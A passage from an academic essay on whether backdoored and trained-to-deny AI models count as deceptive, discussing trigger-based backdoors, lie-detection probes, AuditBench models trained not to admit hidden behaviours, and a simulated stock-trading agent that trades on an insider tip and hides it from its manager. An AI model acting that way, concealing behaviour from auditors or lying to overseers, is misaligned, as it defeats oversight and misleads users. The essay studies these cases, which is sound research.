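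Fallis and Lewis raise a similar objection with a game about an imaginary species whose males choose where to mate according to what they think a female's type is. A female of one type sometimes sends a signal that suggests the other type. She earns 4 and would have earned 0 if the male had known her type, so she benefits in Skyrms's sense. But she could have earned 12 by sending a signal that told him nothing, and 4 is below her average of 4.5. Selection would therefore work against the misleading signal, and her sending it may be a mistake. Fallis and Lewis want the sender's benefit to explain why the misleading signal occurs. The honest supplier doesn't meet this condition, since his network passes inspection because he trained it to read signs. The planter does, since his network passes partly because he needed the inspector to accept it.

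On the functional definition, the accidental backdoor is no more deceptive here than it was in the spam filter, but the absence of a planter also changes what counts as the network working properly. The planted yellow-square network labelled 90.3 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and for the planter only the other 9.7 percent were failures. In the accidental network, the misreadings are the failures, because the supplier made it only to read signs.

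An accidental trigger can acquire a function later. Suppose a supplier trains several networks honestly, notices that one misreads stickered stop signs, and sells that one because he means to exploit the flaw. He has changed none of its weights, but he has chosen it for its flaw, much as natural selection favoured firefly flashes that happened to attract prey. Its accuracy on clean signs now serves to hide the flaw from the inspector.

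The case is different if the supplier knows nothing of the flaw and a stranger discovers it. Gu and colleagues mention other researchers who designed stickers to make a network with no backdoor misread a stop sign. Any misleading function in that case belongs to the stickers, not to the network they mislead.

Some cases fall between planted and accidental. Gu and colleagues tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored classifier of American signs and retrains part of it to read Swedish ones. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9 percent of Swedish signs without the trigger, against 72.7 percent for a network retrained from a classifier without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the other's fell only to 70.2 percent. If the user then sells the Swedish network, she is as honest and as mistaken as the supplier of an accidental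 backdoor, although someone did plant the trigger. Whether the network's errors on Swedish signs have a function probably depends on whether the attacker had such reuse in mind, since they are side effects if he cared only about American stop signs.

A trigger's origin makes no difference to the inspector's test, but it affects what she should have expected beforehand. Suppose that two thirds of the networks she counted as sound have accidental triggers. The 0.45 then divides into 0.15 for networks with no trigger and 0.30 for networks with an accidental one. If the network passes, these become 0.27 and 0.54, while the probability of a planted backdoor is still 0.09. She can be fairly confident that nobody has tampered with the network, but she should still think it more likely than not that some sticker would make it misread a stop sign.

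## A language model trained to answer one user wrongly

The traffic-sign classifier only chose among labels. A language model answers in sentences, which people usually take as statements, so its false outputs look much more like lies. Suppose someone trains a language model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. When asked for the capital of Spain, it answers "Madrid" to Bob and "Lisbon" to Alice. The name is the trigger, so an inspector with a different name would find nothing wrong. Alice sets off the backdoor by giving her name, and she is also the person who ends up with a false belief.

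Smith and colleagues use this model as an example of conditioned deception. The example is based on experiments by Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which used a slightly different cue. They took language models that had already learned to predict the next word from a huge amount of text and *fine-tuned* them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They chose 3,688 questions that a model could already answer and turned 2,579 of them into short dialogues in which a speaker labelled "Assistant 1" always answered correctly and one labelled "Assistant 2" always answered wrongly. They then tested the model on the other 1,109 questions. It generally answered correctly when the prompt contained the first label and wrongly when it contained the second.

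### A known falsehood or a different right answer

Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompting. "Lisbon" is a lie by this definition, since Bob gets the right answer. They also argue that fine-tuning did not overwrite what the models had learned, because the models gave wrong answers even to questions that were not in the training dialogues.

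Wrong answers to new questions are, alone, weak evidence that a model still uses information about the right answer. Almost any answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" is wrong, so a model that had lost all its information about geography would do just as badly. True-or-false questions are better evidence, and the question set included some, such as whether iced tea is a variety of tea grown in Iceland. A model that gets much more than half of these wrong must still be using information about the right answer, as the classifier that gave random wrong labels did.

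The Alice model probably keeps its information about Spain, but it is less clear how the model uses that information when Alice asks. Smith and colleagues describe two possibilities for a model trained to answer wrongly in response to a trigger. The model may represent "Madrid" as the true answer and output something else, or the training may have made the trigger change which answer the model treats as right.

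The second possibility is that the model treats "Lisbon" as the right answer for Alice, much as a clerk writes 4 March as 3/4 for American customers and 4/3 for British ones without lying to anybody. In the Alice model's training examples, "Lisbon" followed Alice's question just as "Madrid" followed Bob's, and nothing need have marked either answer as false. If the model does treat "Lisbon" as right for Alice, it misleads her in much the same way as the model that learned from forum posts that there is a seahorse emoji.

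In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors for language models, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a model trained to claim that the sky is green. Such a model, they write, might still believe that the sky is blue, might sincerely have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned the response as a reflex, like a sneeze, with no internal sign that the claim is false. The Alice model could have a simple reflex of this kind. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and training might have lowered the probability of whichever answer was most likely when Alice's name appears, so that the model gives the second most likely answer instead. The output would then depend on the right answer, although nothing in the network had classed any statement as true or false.

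### Questioning the model

The easiest test is to ask the question again in another context, such as a conversation with Bob. But that shows what the model represents when it is talking to Bob, and it may represent something different when it is talking to Alice.

Smith and colleagues found that a single line of text can have this effect. In its standing instructions, they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it generally still called itself Qwen. If the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the same request made it call itself Gemini again. They concluded that the plain instruction was better described as changing the model's beliefs about itself than as making it lie. Alice's name could have a similar effect on a model trained to respond to it.

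The questioner therefore has to ask while the trigger is present. Pacchiardi and colleagues followed each false answer with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" and "Are you lying?" A version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on single questions and answers maintained its false answers 47 percent of the time. Another version, whose training dialogues also included a follow-up question and a reply confirming the false answer, maintained its false answers every time. How consistently a model maintains a false answer thus depends heavily on its training examples, so it is poor evidence of what the model represents.

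An admission is better evidence if nobody trained the model to make it. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic reports that asking a model whether its own statements are true is a strong baseline for detecting lies, including lies that researchers fine-tuned the model to tell. The post adds that researchers had not trained those models to defend their lies coherently. Someone planting a backdoor could presumably add that training to defeat the test.

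Indirect questions are harder to prepare a model for. Alice might ask for a short story set in the capital of Spain. If the story has a scene in Madrid's Prado, the model is using the right answer even though it gave her the wrong one. If the characters take a tram through Lisbon, her name may affect more than the model's answers to direct questions. Cooney and colleagues used similar tests on models they had trained to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. On new prompts that did not ask about gender, the models' responses reflected the user's gender 60 to 78 percent of the time.

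### Looking for a belief inside the model

Researchers can also look at the model's internal activity. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true, using only some of the numbers the model computes while processing that sentence. This is like inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim she is thinking about.

A probe that gives the right answers may still be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether any language model has a representation that meets these criteria, and they think attributing beliefs to a model without one would not be very useful.

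Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be true on questions we would expect the model to get right. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that true beliefs would explain why it performs so well. But accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had scored over 80 percent on a list of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Many properties correlate with truth in a list of settled facts, because most of those facts are also widely believed and easy to check online.

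Coherence means that the probe's readings should be consistent with each other. If the probe reads "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also read "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and its reading of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should agree with its readings of the two halves. A researcher can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not treat the number as both even and odd. Coherence doesn't single out truth either, since a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass much the same checks.

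Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's activity should work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the benefit of the researcher, who wants to use the probe where she cannot check the answers. They also report some weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that the activity distinguishing true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences.

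The use requirement is that the representation must help determine the model's output, as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher alters its internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation.

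A researcher could use the last criterion to distinguish the possibilities for the Alice model. The researcher first develops a probe using conversations with other users. Then Alice asks whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the model answers "No". The researcher reads the internal mark on the claim that Madrid is the capital, reverses it, and has Alice ask again.

| What the model does with Alice | Mark before the change | Answer after the change |
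|---|---|---|
| Represents the truth and gives the opposite answer | True | Yes |
| Treats a different answer as right | False | Yes |
| Gives a fixed response that bypasses the mark | True, or no mark | No |

The test could mislead because, as Herrmann and Levinstein mention, a model might store truth in the same place for all subjects but with the direction reversed for some. If Alice's name reversed the direction, the probe would read "false" although the model still represented the claim as true. The short story would help here, because the reversal would not make the model place the Prado in Lisbon.

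### Proving that a model holds the contrary belief

People who build lie detectors face the same problem in practice, because they need examples of lies to test the detectors on. Cooney and colleagues define lying as asserting something one believes to be false, so anyone who offers a trained model as an example of a liar must show that it holds the contrary belief, not just that it sometimes outputs falsehoods. The researchers surveyed seven families of test models and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The builders had usually checked that the behaviour appeared, but not whether a consistent belief lay behind it. Most had designed their models for testing auditing methods, where the difference matters less.

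The requirement is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it outputs is itself a kind of lie detection. Builders can therefore supply only models whose lies some method has already detected, so the test leaves out the hardest cases.

The researchers' own solution was to build 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models openly mention the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. Because training also shaped the reasoning, the reasoning might itself have been another trained response. The researchers therefore added indirect tests, like the one about gender.

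They then compared detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. When researchers had only instructed or pressured models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, two kinds of probe scored 0.52 and 0.65. A detector that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had a large advantage because the builders had used that reasoning to check the models' beliefs. The better of the two probes worked well when a prompt produced the gender behaviour and failed when training did, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the failure. We would therefore learn little if a probe failed to react to "Lisbon", because the model might have no contrary belief or the probe might not work on trained falsehoods.

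A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies its replies. It separated the false answers of their fine-tuned GPT-3 models from true ones almost perfectly, but its classifications also closely tracked how likely a model was to give *further* false answers. A detector like this would probably flag the Alice model however that model represents the capital of Spain, because the model answers everything wrongly once it has her name. A version of the same detector scored 0.50 on the trained models of Cooney and colleagues, which kept particular behaviours secret.

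Teaching models to report their own lies has a similar limit. Another post on Anthropic's blog describes fine-tuning models to classify whether they had just lied. The models did this well for the kinds of lie they were trained on, but much less well for other kinds.

### The dog at the door

If the Alice model does represent "Madrid" as true and "Lisbon" as false, its answer to Alice is a known falsehood, but it may still not be an attempt to deceive her. A hostage reading out his kidnappers' statement may know that every word is false and hope that nobody believes it. *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a study of lying in language models, accordingly says that a model lies when its output contradicts what it believes, and reserves "deception" for cases that also involve intent.

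In Smith and colleagues' counterfactual test for intent, a tester changes what the other party believes and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes too. A tester could try this on the dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden.

The tester could have the owner take the dog out, so that she clearly knows it doesn't need to go again, and then look openly sceptical when it whines. A dog that was trying to convince her would have reason to give up or try something else. If it keeps whining as before, Smith and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" that the behaviour is conditioned. It isn't proof, since a dog might misjudge what its owner thinks.

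A dog that does stop is not necessarily reading her mind either, since it may have learned that whining fails when she frowns. The tester would need to give the owner the same knowledge in several different ways. The owner might watch the dog in the garden herself, see it on a camera while the dog watches her, or hear about it from a neighbour. If the dog stops whining in all of these situations, it becomes more plausible that it is responding to what the owner now believes, because the situations have little else in common.

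### Changing what Alice believes

Alice can run the same test with a question that has only two possible answers. She writes that the model has always answered her wrongly, so she will believe the opposite of whatever it tells her. Then she asks whether the capital of Spain is Madrid or Lisbon. A system trying to give her a false belief should now answer "Madrid". A system with a fixed response will answer "Lisbon" as usual, and Alice will correctly conclude that the capital is Madrid.

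Other versions change who is asking. A woman called Alice might write under her surname but mention enough about herself to be recognisable, or a different Alice might use the model. Someone who meant to mislead the first Alice would still mislead her under her surname, and would have no reason to mislead the second. The trained model would probably answer the first Alice correctly and the second wrongly, because its cue is the name.

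If the model gives Alice the same answer whatever she believes, its behaviour is no evidence that it represents her beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* states the general rule that we cannot identify a belief from behaviour that does not respond to it. The model would similarly fail Ward and colleagues' test for intention, because it would still answer "Lisbon" if Alice were already certain to believe it.

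Smith and colleagues class the model as conditioned because it "seems likely" that it is executing a response to its training, and not trying to make Alice believe anything. This is a judgement about an illustrative case, and they report no test of it. The model's training supports their judgement. They point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes. Each training example pairs a question with an answer, whether or not Alice was convinced, so the model could reproduce all of the examples without representing her state of mind.

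The wrong answers resemble human lies in some ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that they are nearly always plausible. For example, a model asked who developed Windows 95 will name a company. But a model that simply output its second most probable answer would usually give plausible answers too.

A different training method would weaken the case that the wrong answers are a reflex. If the trainer had rewarded the model each time Alice came away with a false belief, a model that adapted its answers to her would have done better than one that gave the same answers regardless. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* describes models that learned to give false answers because the evaluator training them made systematic mistakes and would accept those answers. It argues that these lies are intentional, because the models were trained to be judged truthful. Smith and colleagues think it conceivable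 that even fine-tuning on examples gives a model a deceptive strategy, since training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has sometimes changed a model's behaviour much more widely. They ask whether the same is true of the language models in a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which misbehave only when a trigger phrase is present.

If the Alice model did switch to "Madrid" after Alice's warning, the unfamiliar message might merely have disrupted the trained response. The tester would need to compare the warning's effect with that of an equally unfamiliar message that had no bearing on what Alice believed. Smith and colleagues point out another difficulty. We can usually infer what a dog or other animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. But we are unsure what the Alice model believes or wants, and it is hard to say what it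 would gain if Alice thought that Lisbon was in Spain.

The functional definition avoids these questions because it depends on what the planter wanted. If he wanted Alice to be misinformed, the false answers have a misleading function even if they are a reflex. This is a clearer case than the spam filter, whose bad outputs could serve the planter without giving anyone a false belief. But Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their models to produce falsehoods for testing a lie detector. They knew the answers were false, and the answers would have served this purpose equally well if nobody had believed them.

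## Language models asked about their own hidden behaviour

An inspector who suspects that a language model has a hidden behaviour can ask it. If the model has one and answers "no", it has made a false statement about itself to someone who wanted the truth. That seems closer to a cover-up than anything the spam filter did, but people can only cover up what they know about. If the office worker didn't know he was prone to fainting and told his employer he wasn't, he would be wrong but not hiding anything. The cashier who steals from the till would be lying if she denied it. Whether a model's denial is more like his or hers depends partly on what information about itself the model can use when it answers.

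### What models report about their training

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, without describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on smaller models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller, certain rewards. The researchers told it that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. It answered questions of this kind correctly every time. A model that had learned to write insecure code reported this in 85 percent of its answers. Two more had learned to steer a conversation until the other person used a certain word, and their answers revealed the word 66 and 56 percent of the time.

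None of these behaviours had a trigger. Betley and colleagues also tested backdoored models, with weaker results. The models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor without the trigger in the prompt, but by default they could not output the trigger.

According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues tested for the trigger by showing the model an example of the bad output, asking it for a prompt that would produce that output, and checking whether the prompt contained the trigger. Models tend to fail this test because of the "reversal curse". A model that has often seen the trigger followed by insecure code learns to produce the code when given the trigger, but not the trigger when given the code. Betley and colleagues had some success with large models, including GPT-4o, by also training them on the same examples in reverse order.

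Shen and colleagues found that this did not hold for models about a tenth the size of the largest open model. They asked two backdoored models to guess their own triggers and scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. Both models scored 0. After training on reversed examples, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even though Shen and colleagues counted only the best of 200 guesses.

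A further round of training raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1 across five backdoors. The model proposed a trigger, a program tried it on ten requests, and the model received a reward if the trigger produced the bad behaviour. Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the model could have found the triggers by trial and error rather than by recalling them. The scores often jumped suddenly, which might suggest that the information was already in the network, but one lucky guess could have had the same effect because the program stored promising guesses and reused them.

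Two 2026 studies also found that models given no help rarely or never reported their hidden behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned models of three sizes to have various behaviours. Models of every size described those behaviours less than 10 percent of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, questioned a model that had learned to give confident but false answers to trivia questions, such as "Paris" for the capital of Latvia. It never reported this tendency in 500 answers about itself.

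Bozoukov and colleagues offer a possible explanation of why triggers make self-report harder. They reproduced the accurate self-reports by adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on gambles may work in roughly this way, as a constant push towards risk that affects both the model's choices and the word it picks to describe itself. If a backdoor pushes the model only when the trigger is present, a question without the trigger leaves the model's self-description unchanged. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier research in which self-reports weakened when behaviour depended on a narrow trigger.

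### Answers that any assistant would give

A model's correct answer about itself is not always evidence of self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve language models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked the models to predict their own behaviour. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Across the nine sets, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

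The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose to 0.24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models' self-predictions mostly reflected their general beliefs about AI assistants. The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was that, where a high rate would be harmful, they estimated their own rates about 15 percentage points below those of assistants in general.

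*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion. It trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same data. The two results are compatible, because Blandfort and Pawar mostly questioned models without such training. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting it, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly and the training also changed the behaviour.

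These results make it hard to interpret a model's denial that it has a backdoor. A model without a backdoor will presumably deny having one, because that is what assistants say about themselves. A backdoored model that gives the same answer may be repeating this stock description, which is false in its case. A "yes" also needs a comparison, ideally with a model trained on the same examples but with the trigger scattered among them at random, because the model might be reporting only that its training was unusual.

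### Models trained not to admit their behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, studied models whose silence had a more definite cause. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained it not to admit to that behaviour. They used two methods for each stage, which made 56 models. One behaviour resembles the Alice model's, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others, such as constant flattery, have no trigger and are hidden only in that the model doesn't acknowledge them.

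Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the behaviours were present by creating 50 scenarios for each one and having another language model score the replies. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. They then measured admissions with 50 further prompts, some of which supplied the opening words of the model's reply. A reply counted as an admission only if the model described its actual behaviour, so flattering the questioner did not count.

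Sheshadri and colleagues give these average rates of admission for the stronger of the two ways of training against it:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Before training against admission | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that demonstrate the behaviour | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents that describe the behaviour | about 51% | about 2% |

The models trained on documents had read fictional reports about an AI system, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and the researchers later told them that they were PRISM-4. Their admissions may have shown only that they remembered what they had read. The models trained on conversations had seen no such description, so their 9 percent is more relevant to self-knowledge, and Sheshadri and colleagues call it a surprising demonstration of introspection. Even so, an assistant that guessed "flattery" when pressed to name a hidden fault would sometimes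 be right. Putting the same prompts to a model without this training would show how often such guesses succeed.

The measure also does not distinguish a model that flatly denied its behaviour from one that changed the subject. Both count as not admitting it, but only the first made a false statement.

A behaviour that a model never admits may still be easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had another language model question each of the 56 models and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only conversation, this investigator included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5 percent of attempts. For the model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, it did so in 60 of 64 attempts.

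### What a denial adds to a backdoor

Suppose the company replaces its spam filter with a language model, and the supplier plants the same backdoor in it. The engineer, who has now read about backdoors, asks the model whether any phrase would get a message into the inbox regardless of its content. It answers "No" because the supplier has trained it to.

With the spam filter, it was unclear whether the engineer had a false belief or had just never considered the matter. Here she has asked, and if she accepts the answer, she falsely believes that there is no such phrase, so even Mahon, who distinguishes ignorance from error, can count her as deceived. Her belief also meets the evidence requirement, because it rests on an answer that the supplier arranged. The supplier has therefore deceived her under the traditional definition, more clearly than it did by staying silent.

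The model's "No" also has a clearer misleading function than anything the spam filter produced, because it helps the supplier only if it misleads the engineer or at least leaves them uninformed. It is meant to appear when somebody inspects the product, like the low emissions of Volkswagen's cars in laboratory tests. Like the spam filter, the model meets the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, which does not require intention.

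The models in AuditBench are a less clear case. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted models that would be hard to investigate, and they told their investigator that there was a hidden behaviour to find. An investigator who knows this will not believe a denial. The researchers needed the model to withhold information, which it could do without giving anyone a false belief. This fits Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition better than their 2023 one, because the 2017 definition covers victims who merely fail to learn something. If a customer who knew nothing about its training used the same model, the case would fit both definitions.

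How much a customer would be misled depends on how often she expects a model with a hidden behaviour to admit it. Suppose half the models on the market have a hidden behaviour, and those models admit it in 9 percent of their replies. If each reply is independent, such a model has just under a 1 percent chance (0.91^50) of answering 50 questions without an admission. A customer who hears none can lower her estimate that the model has a hidden behaviour from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If such models admit it in only 1 percent of replies, the chance of hearing no admission is about 60 percent, and her estimate should fall only to about 38 percent. A customer who does not know that someone trained the model against admission will settle on 1 percent when her estimate should be 38 percent. Real models vary far more than this example allows, but it illustrates how training against admission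 can make an otherwise sensible inference unreliable.

### A denial can be a trained response

Whether the model itself is deceptive is harder to settle. Training that produces a false "No" may add only another link between a cue and a response. The hidden phrase triggers the hidden behaviour, and a question about hidden phrases triggers "No". The supplier knows how the two links are related and set up the second to protect the first, but the model need not represent any relation between them. If it doesn't, its false answer protects the backdoor without being part of a plan by the model.

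As with the Alice model, the training examples in AuditBench did not depend on what the questioner ended up believing, so a model could have satisfied them just by learning to give unrevealing replies. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of models' claims not to be conscious, makes the general point that a trained denial may be evidence of the training rather than of the facts it concerns.

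If the denial is a habit, it is therefore not deceptive under the definitions that require an intention, and neither is the spam filter. The engineer could tell the model that she has already signed the contract and that its answer cannot affect her decision. If it would still answer "No", it fails Ward and colleagues' test for intending to influence her. It also fails to meet Thormann's definition unless it has something like a belief that the phrase exists and something like a desire that she not find out.

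A habit of saying "No" may not be enough to pass every kind of questioning. A model with a hidden preference for Russia's interests might have to discuss its opinions on other countries, explain a biased answer that the user quotes back to it, and describe how a rival model would differ. To avoid revealing the preference in all these cases, it may need to be sensitive to what it must not reveal. Training against admission would then favour a model that used information about its own behaviour. It is unknown whether this happened in AuditBench, because a model that had only learned to say "No" could also have a low rate of admission.

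### What would show that a model denies because it knows

A receptionist tells a client that her boss is in a meeting, because he has told her to say so whenever that client calls. She may know that he is playing golf, or she may have no idea where he is. Her words don't show which, but her other actions might. If she sends visitors away and lets the cleaner into his office, she is relying on his absence while denying it. To find out whether a model that denies a hidden behaviour is in a similar position, a tester has to establish that the model has information about the behaviour and that this information affects the denial.

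Sheshadri and colleagues infer that their models "are aware" of their hidden behaviours because the models admitted to them before the second stage of training. This fits the sense of "know" that Kutsyk and Zieliński describe, in which a model knows something if it reports it under some conditions, even though it usually suppresses it. But the second stage suppressed the admissions, and it might also have removed the information behind them.

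Some evidence suggests that models retain information about their hidden behaviour even when they don't report it. Shenoy and colleagues trained an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights, on many models with known behaviours so that each model would describe its own. With the adapter added, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. One of them favoured Anthropic's researchers and had never disclosed this under direct questioning, but now did so in up to a quarter of its replies.

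The adapter shows that training left a readable trace in the network, but not that the model used this trace when it answered without the adapter. The adapter can also produce false reports. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to a model that switched to French in response to a certain trigger, nearly every reply confidently described some other behaviour that the model did not have.

Sheshadri and colleagues asked the model that favours Anthropic's researchers to write a *user's* message instead of describing itself, and it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, their investigator found the hidden behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, though it rarely did so through ordinary conversation. The models evidently retained information about the cue. But they may have been reproducing the kind of user that appeared in their training,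 without representing their own behaviour towards that user. The criteria for belief that applied to the Alice model would also apply to the claim that these models represented their own behaviour.

Making a model more honest in general might be a cleaner test, because it adds no information about the behaviour in question. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that some of the best ways to make models truthful were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. If a model admitted a specific hidden behaviour after such training, the information must already have been available to it. But the admission would have to be correct. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's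 success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

Showing that the information causes the denial is harder, because a bare "No" is the right answer for a model without a hidden behaviour and the expected one from a model that is hiding something. Removing the behaviour would not change the answer, so the tester has to look at what else the model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method the tester could adapt, which inserts the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checks whether the model's reports about itself change. The models sometimes noticed and named the concept, although this ability was "highly unreliable". A tester could similarly suppress whatever pattern carries the information about a model's preference for Russia. If the model had been using that information to steer conversations away from the subject,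 it should stop doing so, even though it would still answer "No" to a direct question.

A second experiment would separate knowledge from habit by giving a model new behaviours to hide. Researchers would take a model trained to deny one behaviour and fine-tune it to have two more, one harmful and one harmless, such as ending every email with a remark about the weather. They would give it no examples of how to answer questions about either. They would also need a comparison model with the two new behaviours but no training in denial, to check that it would report them. A model with a habit of denying only the first behaviour should report both new ones, while a model with a general habit of denial should report neither. If the model reported the remarks about the weather but denied the harmful behaviour, it would be distinguishing between them by something its training in denial never covered,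 such as the consequences of discovery.

The tester would also vary what the questioner already knows, as in the counterfactual test for the Alice model. If an engineer already has proof of the trigger phrase, a model that denies the phrase to keep her ignorant of it no longer has a reason to do so. She would have to tell the model that she has proof without quoting the phrase, because the model could copy a quoted phrase as its answer. She might say that she has found the phrase and has already removed the model from service.

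In all of these tests, somebody trained the model to deny its behaviour, so the denial can always be explained more simply as a trained response. A denial that nobody had trained directly would be better evidence of deception, especially if it appeared only when the model had done something the questioner would object to. It would still not be conclusive, because language models learn from text in which many people deny what they have done.

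## A simulated stock trader that hides an illegal trade

The models that denied their hidden behaviours had been trained to do so. In a well-known earlier experiment, a model hid information without such training. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, play an investment manager at a fictional firm. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and in some runs hid the tip from its manager when it reported the trade. Shkolnikov, who rebuilt the scenario in 2026 to study what causes such behaviour, notes that the prompt did not directly tell the model to lie.

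### The trade and the report

In Shkolnikov's version, the model plays "Alpha", an automated system that manages a portfolio for WhiteStone Inc. Its manager, Amy, writes that the firm had a weak quarter and needs a much stronger one. Other colleagues have found no promising trades and expect the market to fall. An employee, Sally, mentions in confidence that a merger is about to be announced and that management would disapprove of trading on this information. In the original experiment, the model then chose whether to buy the shares. If it did, it had to report the trade to Amy, who later asked whether it had known about the announcement beforehand.

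The model also wrote out its reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, quotes a passage in which the model reasons that it "can't admit to acting on insider information" and plans a report that will not raise suspicion.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario on seven models with publicly available weights in *When Agents Collude*. They combined four sets of standing instructions, ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each model 100 times on each combination. No prompt told the models to use the tip or to hide it.

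| What the model did | Rate |
|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of all runs |
| Hid or misrepresented the tip in its report | 90.8% of runs with such a trade |
| Kept this up when Amy asked directly | 96.5% of runs with a misleading report |

All three happened in 31.0 percent of runs. Another language model classified the runs, so some labels may be wrong. The rates could also be quite different for GPT-4 or the much stronger models of 2026. But once the tested models had made the trade, they rarely admitted why. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, reasoned that it had to answer Amy without revealing the tip, and then told her that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

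### Deceiving in order to get something

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the original experiment, defines strategic deception in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Smith and colleagues adopted this definition, which fits the simulated trader's behaviour well. "Strategic" means that the deceiver is pursuing a goal, which is a matter of degree. A politician who lies consistently to gain power is strategically deceptive, while a compulsive liar who tells many people unconnected lies is not. A language model that flatters its users also doesn't qualify, unless there is evidence that it does so to further some goal.

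Apollo adapted this definition from those of Ward and colleagues and of Park and colleagues. It dropped Ward and colleagues' condition on what the deceiver believes, partly because someone may deceive by making a claim he thinks is only probably false. It also replaced "intentionally" with the phrase about outcomes, which it considers nearly equivalent in theory but much easier to check. Unlike Park and colleagues, it counts failed attempts, which matters here because Amy does not exist, so nobody formed a false belief about the trade.

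The trade also provides evidence that the Alice model's answers lacked. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses may contradict itself, leaving us no way to tell which statement reflects its belief, whereas the best evidence of deceit in people is an action that contradicts what they claim. Here the log contains the tip, the trade and the false explanation, in that order, and the written reasoning often connects them. Smith and colleagues think that labelling a model as deceptive is generally unambiguous when it clearly states an intention to deceive, though they also raise an objection to this experiment.

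### A bluff

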